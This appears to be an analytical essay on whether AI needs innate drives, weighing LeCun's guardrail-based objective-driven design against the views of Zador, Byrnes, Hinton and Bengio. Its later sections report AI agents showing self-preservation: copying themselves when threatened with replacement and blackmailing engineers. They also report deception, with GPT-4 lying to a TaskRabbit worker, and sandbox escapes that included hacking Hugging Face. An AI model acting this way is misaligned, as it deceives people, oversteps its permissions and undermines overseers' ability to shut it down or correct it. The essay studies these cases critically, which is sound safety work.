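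In at least one case, engineers can copy innate skills without innate drives such as hunger or fear. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Zador, Alexei Koulakov and others turned the bottleneck into an algorithm. A small network, standing in for the genome, receives the positions of two units in a larger network and predicts the strength of the connection between them. Zador says that this compressed image-recognition networks by factors of 100 to 1,000, and that the rebuilt networks worked almost as well as the originals with no further training.

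But an image classifier doesn't have to decide what to do. Many of Zador's other examples are drives, such as the inborn attraction of sharks to blood and aversion of rats to fox urine. He groups the problems an animal must solve as the "four Fs": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. One could copy a rat's sense of smell without its aversion to foxes, but then the machine would need some other reason to act on what it smells.

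### Zador's later view of alignment

In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador said that much of behaviour comes from "deep, innate drives". He thinks AI should copy the way animals trade off these drives, though an AI's drives could be quite different. He wants a robot that washes his dishes, doesn't step on him and does something sensible if the house catches fire.

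He calls this problem alignment, though it is narrower than what most safety researchers mean by value alignment. Engineers usually combine several objectives in a weighted sum. Zador considers this "a very impoverished way of representing objectives" and says it tends to be brittle. The intrinsic cost in LeCun's 2022 design is such a sum.

It is hard to balance an animal's drives with fixed weights. Suppose danger has a weight of 10 and hunger a weight of 1. A nearby predator with a danger score of 0.5 then has a weighted danger of 5, and once hunger rises above 5, the animal goes to eat next to the predator. Raising the weight on danger to 100 prevents this until hunger rises above 50, but a rustling leaf with a danger score of 0.01 then has a weighted danger of 1, enough to scare a moderately hungry animal away from its food. Real animals manage both cases. LeCun's configurator could help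 by changing the weights to suit the situation, but it would need a way to choose them, and Zador says nobody understands how animals do it.

Zador also thinks designers can turn down the drive to survive. An individual ant would rather not die, he says, but it readily sacrifices itself for the colony. This is a better example than the elephants and orangutans of 2019, because it concerns survival and not just dominance. It shows that evolution can make self-preservation weak when something else matters more. But ants also defend their colony fiercely, so a robot with no concern for itself could still protect its task.

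Zador's view of the danger seems to have shifted somewhat. In 2019 he dismissed Russell's murderous coffee robot as an unnatural solution to an artificial problem. In his essay for The Transmitter, *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, he writes that optimising for a single goal could lead to alignment problems, and gives the example of an AI that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. He expects learning how animals balance goals to help.

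Having several goals would probably help with the paper clip problem if one of the other goals was to leave people unharmed. It would help less with the problem of an AI resisting shutdown. The dishwashing robot can't step on anyone when it is off, but it also can't wash dishes or raise an alarm, so two of its three objectives give it a reason to stay on.

Zador has another safety argument that doesn't depend on drives. A self-driving car might have fewer accidents than people and still occasionally run down a child whom any human driver would have seen. He thinks people will accept such machines only if their mistakes look like human mistakes, and that this requires building them to work more like us. This is a good reason to copy human perception but a weaker one to copy human motives, because some human wrongdoing is deliberate.

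### Byrnes's two systems

Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's cost module for lacking code for kindness, thinks Zador's 2019 paper overlooks a basic division in the brain. He explains this division in two posts from his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he revised in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* proposes that over 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex and cerebellum, starts out useless and has to learn everything it does. The other parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, work from birth. *Two subsystems* calls these the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem supplies the drives and trains the Learning Subsystem by sending it reward signals.

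Mice show how the two differ. The circuit that detects an approaching bird is in the brainstem and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have put this detector in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and so genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a bird.

Byrnes's evidence is mostly indirect. Some researchers think that newborns' movements come mainly from below the cortex. Different areas of cortex do very different jobs but have a similar structure, as one would expect if they all ran much the same learning algorithm. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny cells whose exact connections seem to be random, and an animal can use random connections only by learning what they are good for. Byrnes is confident in the hypothesis but isn't sure how many neuroscientists share it, and he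 expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject it. He has narrowed it since the first version, which included a region called the pallidum among the parts that learn from scratch.

Byrnes agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence is separate from the drives evolution gave us, but he draws the opposite conclusion about safety, because those drives include sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. Intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine these social drives any more than it would a drive to dominate. A machine with neither could still have reason to seek control, because control is useful for many goals (instrumental convergence), and it would treat people well only when that served some other goal.

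Byrnes expects developers to leave social drives out. To build a capable machine, they will need to copy the brain's learning system and add a few drives that make it learn, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language. Even curiosity may be necessary only early in training, since an experienced machine would seek information because it is useful. He argues that kindness isn't necessary, since high-functioning sociopaths are intelligent without it. Developers will then add whatever objective they want the machine to pursue. He gives the example of a drive to increase a bank balance, which works well until the machine is able to hack the bank.

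Byrnes uses Hawkins as an example of how people miss the problem. As Byrnes paraphrases him, Hawkins argues that copying the cortex is safe because the cortex, like a map, has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Any useful machine also needs something to steer it, and the machine's safety depends on that part. This also seems to me the right answer to the 2019 article, in which LeCun and Zador explain where dangerous drives come from in animals but not what should replace them in machines.

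The prediction about developers is the weaker part of the case. LeCun's list of drives included pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain, so at least one prominent designer thought of social drives, even if he didn't say how to build them. The argument also applies specifically to brain-like systems with an explicit reward function. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes does not regard today's LLMs as AGI and thinks recent progress leaves the problem unsolved. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take less time or more.

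### Studying brains to make AI safer

Mineault and colleagues are more hopeful in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Their main evidence is that humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore without constantly getting hurt, understand what others mean and cooperate. They propose to copy the brain's representations and architecture, to build robust sensory and motor systems by imitating brain data and bodies, and to fine-tune AI systems on recordings of brain activity. They also want to use neuroscience methods to look inside AI systems, and to scale up designs based on human cognition.

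People are good evidence that intelligence and cooperation can go together, but they tell us little about which features of the brain produce the cooperation. Most of these proposals deal with perception, thought and movement. If Byrnes is right about the two systems, copying the brain's representations would mainly reproduce the results of learning. That could still prevent accidents, such as a car mistaking a bag for an obstacle, but it wouldn't necessarily make a machine care about people.

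Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, notes that much NeuroAI research uses "alignment" to mean making a network's internal representations resemble a brain's. This usage makes it easy to miss that a network could do very well on that measure and have any objective. Cheung also questions whether the brain should be the standard, since greater intelligence may be possible.

Research on looking inside AI systems is more relevant to drives, because it might reveal what a machine is trying to do. Byrnes supports such research but warns against relying on it, because a brain-like machine would have millions of unlabeled concepts that would keep changing as it learned. Developers who stopped to check them might also lose out to a careless competitor.

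The remaining option is to build the social drives themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes distinguished AGI that people control from AGI with social instincts like ours. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, favours something like the second. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that maternal instincts could keep AI from taking over, though this is a proposal rather than an experimental result. Research on the brain's training signals might show how to build such drives. Adam Marblestone, who also signed the NeuroAI paper, suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised cost functions into the brain. He discusses Byrnes's two systems in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

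A maternal drive would need some way to recognise whom to care for. The concept of "my child" could not be built into a brain that learns its concepts from scratch, so in animals the drive relies on simpler cues, which can mislead a parent. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick begs convincingly.

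## LeCun's guardrails and the behaviour of AI agents, 2023 to 2026

LeCun has himself proposed building protective drives into machines. In a 2023 interview with WIRED, which AIPressRoom reposted, he said that intelligent machines would not want to dominate people because "We'll design them not to". He added that putting drives into AI systems was the only way to make them controllable and safe. In 2019 he and Zador had found it reassuring that machines had no drives of their own. By 2023 he was relying on drives that engineers had yet to build, and he said there was no demonstration of the design.

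In LeCun's design, which he calls objective-driven AI, a system predicts the outcomes of possible actions and chooses those that best meet its explicit objectives. The design's safety depends on guardrail objectives, which are fixed and meant to rule out unsafe actions whatever the task.

### How the guardrails would work

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, kept the modules of his 2022 design but divided the objective into two parts. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrail objectives add a cost for unsafe states. For a plan of n steps, with w as the weight on safety, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

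F = Task(s[n]) + w × (G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[n]))

The task term scores only the final state, while the guardrail term G scores every state on the way. Running somebody over therefore counts against a plan even if the robot ends up in the right place.

LeCun also wants guardrails at every level of planning. His example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level of the planner considers the distance to Paris and decides to go to the airport. Reaching the airport becomes the task for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Each level describes the world in its own terms, so each needs its own guardrails. Rules against hitting pedestrians or using someone else's plane ticket work only at levels whose descriptions include pedestrians or tickets, respectively.

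LeCun wants objective-driven systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning an LLM changes which answers it is likely to give, but developers can't be sure what it will do in situations they didn't train it on. An objective-driven system would check each plan before acting, even in a new situation, and engineers could inspect and test the guardrails separately from the rest of the system. This is an advantage, provided that the world model, the guardrail terms and the optimiser all work as intended.

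A guardrail can score a harm only if the world model predicts it. LeCun's models leave out unpredictable details, much as the gas laws ignore the positions of individual molecules (a comparison he makes in the interview with LeCun and Manyika). But some of those details matter for safety. A toddler's next move is hard to predict, yet a robot carrying a knife has to account for it. In the Harvard slides, the model handles uncertainty by producing a range of plausible futures, so that the machine can plan for the average case or the worst case. If there is a 1 percent chance that the toddler runs into the robot's path, planning for the average case gives that harm only 1 percent of its full weight. Planning for the worst case might mean that the robot never moves while a child is in the room. Designers would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, whatever architecture they use.

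The guardrail terms have to recognise unsafe states, including unusual ones. LeCun's argument against LLMs shows why this is difficult. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens has only a 37 percent chance of being correct. The same arithmetic applies if a guardrail wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000 and the planner considers 1,000 unsafe plans. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If that plan also completes the task faster than the safe ones, the planner will choose it. Both calculations are too pessimistic because they assume that errors are independent and never corrected, but if LeCun relies on the first, he has to accept that the second also applies.

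Finally, the optimiser has to find a safe plan. LeCun lists several methods, including gradient descent and tree search, but he told Manyika that most interesting search problems are intractable. A real planner would often have to settle for a good enough plan, which could still violate a guardrail. The machine would then need a separate check to reject the plan, and something safe to do instead. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but not always for a car on a motorway.

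### Costs and constraints

In the formula above, unsafe behaviour adds a cost, which a large enough benefit can outweigh if the cost is finite. Suppose a robot is carrying a kitchen knife to the sink. The short route takes 10 seconds but passes close to a person, and a detour takes 30 seconds. The task cost is the time in seconds, and passing close to the person adds a penalty of 25. The short route has a total cost of 35 and the detour 30, so the robot takes the detour. If a chair in the way lengthens the detour to 60 seconds, the robot takes the short route.

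With a constraint, the planner instead discards every plan that brings the knife within a metre of a person and then picks the fastest of the rest, so the robot takes the detour however long it is. If no plan is left, the robot waits.

The Harvard slides call the guardrails costs and have the planner minimise them together with the task's cost. LeCun later described them as constraints that the system must obey. Constraints are better for a rule such as keeping knives away from people, but they don't help when a measurement is wrong. In the earlier example of the robot with a low battery, a rule that a person's displeasure must stay below 0.1 would still allow the robot to take the charger if the detector wrongly read 0.05.

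### Submission and empathy

In August 2025, Hinton argued for giving AI maternal instincts at a conference in Las Vegas, saying that keeping machines permanently subservient wouldn't work. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists simpler rules LeCun wanted to add, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm around when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

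The two proposals are less alike than LeCun suggested. Hinton wanted machines to care for people because he did not expect them to keep obeying, whereas LeCun wanted them to both obey and care. Obedience and empathy conflict whenever one person orders a machine to hurt another. A machine that puts obedience first is dangerous when a malicious person controls it, while one that puts empathy first will sometimes refuse orders, perhaps including an order to shut down while somebody needs its help.

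The simple rules are much easier to build because a robot can measure the distance between its arm and a person. Empathy would probably need a trained network, like the displeasure detector in the battery example. The machine's safety would then depend on training again, though in a smaller part of the system that is easier to test.

LeCun compared the guardrails to the instincts of animals. He noted that evolution gave parents a drive to protect their young, and that as a side effect people also look after helpless or cute animals of other species, including some that they might otherwise eat. The drive thus extends beyond its original purpose, but other motives can outweigh it, since many people who would happily bottle-feed a lamb also eat meat.

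He used a similar comparison in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, likening guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave humans. The Decoder reported that Brown compared evolution to the training of LLMs. Evolution favours leaving more offspring, training favours making fewer prediction errors, and both of these simple rules can produce complicated abilities that nobody designed. Brown's comparison weakens the 2019 argument that machines are safe from evolved drives because they never evolved, though minimising prediction errors doesn't directly reward survival as natural selection does.

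### Should AI have goals?

Bengio proposes building AI without goals because he worries that systems trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead people. Fortune describes his "Scientist AI" as a system that would try to understand the world rather than act in it. Developers would train it to give truthful answers through transparent, probabilistic reasoning, without trying to please or persuade anyone.

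LeCun attacked this idea in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. In a post reproduced on a blog under the title *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He recommended the exact opposite of Bengio's approach, namely building systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails they must obey.

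LeCun is right that even a pure predictor has an objective, in that training minimises its errors. But Bengio is talking about the finished system, and a machine that only answers questions doesn't have to choose actions by how well they serve a goal. The more serious problem for Bengio is that people want AI to do things as well as answer questions. Somebody could write a program that asks a Scientist AI which action would make the most money, carries out the answer and asks again. The program and the predictor together would be an agent, even if the predictor had no goals.

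LeCun and Bengio agreed that LLMs are unsafe. LeCun's reason was that LLMs have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text" used to train them. This is an important concession about the 2019 article's argument from natural selection. Machines never went through natural selection, but the people who wrote the training text did, and a machine that imitates them may imitate their fear of death and desire for power.

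LeCun's alternative requires a system to fulfil its goal and obey its guardrails, but the system can't do both when every way of reaching the goal breaks a rule. The guardrails work as constraints only if the system gives up the task in those cases.

### AMI Labs

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), launched in January 2026. It is based in Paris, according to SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026), and develops world models rather than LLMs. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes these as models for industry. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* reported that, at launch, the company was in talks to raise $500 million at a $3.5 billion valuation. Built In lists factory robots, self-driving cars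 and surgical robots as possible uses of the technology.

These would be good places to test the simpler guardrails. Engineers could run the same planner with and without a guardrail, on tasks where the unsafe route is faster, and count how often the robot comes too close to a worker. They could then repeat the test with clothing, tools or movements that were not in the guardrail's training data. A comparable test for submission to humans would be much harder to design, because a machine that is unable to resist people looks the same as one that is unwilling to.

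### What LLM agents do when threatened with replacement

LLM agents are LLMs that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They differ from the machines LeCun wants to build, but researchers can use them to check whether systems that never evolved can behave as if they wanted to survive.

In July 2025, Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after researchers said they would replace it. He said this showed that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". An April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, compared Hinton's story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy around the world at all costs and to treat nothing else as important. They then gave it a company email saying it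 would be shut down because the company no longer shared that goal. The email also made clear that the chatbot could copy itself. The essay concluded that the chatbot cared about being shut down only because a human had told it to.

That isn't quite right, because the researchers told the chatbot to care about renewable energy, and copying itself was a way to keep working on that. The test is therefore poor evidence of a survival instinct, but it demonstrates fairly directly Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee would protect itself only so that it could fetch the coffee. The essay is right that the test was heavily staged. The email pointed towards copying, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would think of it during ordinary work.

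Hinton told Quanta that he had based the story on a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's document describing the model's training and safety tests. The essay may therefore be criticising a different prompt from the one behind his story. Hinton also appealed to instrumental convergence, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent will adopt survival as a subgoal even if nobody gives it that goal.

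Bengio makes the same argument in a World Economic Forum podcast, where he describes models that might copy themselves to other computers or blackmail the engineer in charge of replacing them. He adds that one doesn't need to assume they are conscious.

Imitation could also explain such behaviour. In an earlier test, researchers told GPT-4 to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta points out that the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with impaired vision, so GPT-4 was likely to write this, although a common excuse can also be a useful lie.

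Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the Apollo test. They could tell the chatbot that its replacement will work just as hard on renewable energy. An agent that copies itself only to complete its task would then have no reason to do so, but one that imitates frightened robots from science fiction might still do it. Researchers could also remove the hint in the email and the words about pursuing the goal at all costs. If the chatbot stopped copying itself, the prompt would be largely responsible for the original result. More than one explanation could be correct, since a model might learn from human stories how a determined agent behaves and then behave that way because the task calls for it.

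Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects Hinton's general argument. She told Quanta that a person sent to get a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. Her example shows that intelligence can exist without ruthless pursuit of one goal. But people also care about many other things, including other people, and the example doesn't show that a machine without those concerns would behave like a person. She also warned that an AI with access to someone's bank account could cause a catastrophe even if it was only playing a role.

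Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told Quanta that a machine would truly care about survival only if it had something like a living body that had to keep working to maintain itself and could fail. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but overheats when it uses them. Such a robot would put its own existence before its user's goals, and might ask to put off a job until tomorrow. Today's LLMs have nothing like such a body. LeCun's 2022 robot, with its hunger and pain, would come somewhat closer, although an engineer could still repair it.

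An agent can protect itself without caring about survival. A chess program, for example, defends its king because losing it loses the game. Di Paolo is describing what it takes to care about survival, so his view doesn't refute Hinton. Quanta thinks it does, because on Di Paolo's view survival would have to be a machine's main goal and not a subgoal.

### Leaky sandboxes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports three major incidents by early September in which AI agents got out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to limit what software can reach. Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human and hides more important problems.

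LeCun had told Brown that LLMs pose no existential threat because they can't truly plan. This argument has become hard to defend, since breaking into another company's systems takes several steps, even if LLMs plan differently from the machines he prefers. LeCun had also acknowledged to Manyika that some newer systems are no longer pure LLMs. They generate many possible answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he called a primitive form of search.

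On 1 October, Forlini (2026) reported a different defence by LeCun in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He considered the incidents totally preventable and said many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

If LeCun is right about the agents, the incidents support his claim that people don't need to treat machines as if they had a lust for power. But the incidents support Russell at least as much. Russell's coffee robot also does what it was asked to do, and attacks a person because that helps. Unless OpenAI asked its agents to break into Hugging Face, the agents did their task by a method nobody had asked for. Russell described this danger in 2019, and LeCun's explanation doesn't reduce it.

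The answer also undermines LeCun's confidence in designers. In 2019 he said that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards. In 2026 he accused leading AI companies of building terrible safeguards for systems already in use. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the incidents, but somebody has to build them, just as somebody has to build guardrails. An OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Forlini shared LeCun's low opinion of the labs' cybersecurity but drew the opposite conclusion, naming it as one of the main reasons AI may cause great harm.

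LeCun can fairly object that his machines wouldn't be LLMs. If LLMs protect themselves because they are imitating people, their behaviour is weak evidence about a planner that learned how the world works from video and gets its goals from engineers. The evidence is more relevant if they protect themselves because doing so helps with their task, since LeCun's design searches directly for the actions that best achieve a goal. Apollo's researchers had to tell a chatbot that nothing mattered except its task, but a machine built to LeCun's design would pursue only its task whenever its guardrails failed.
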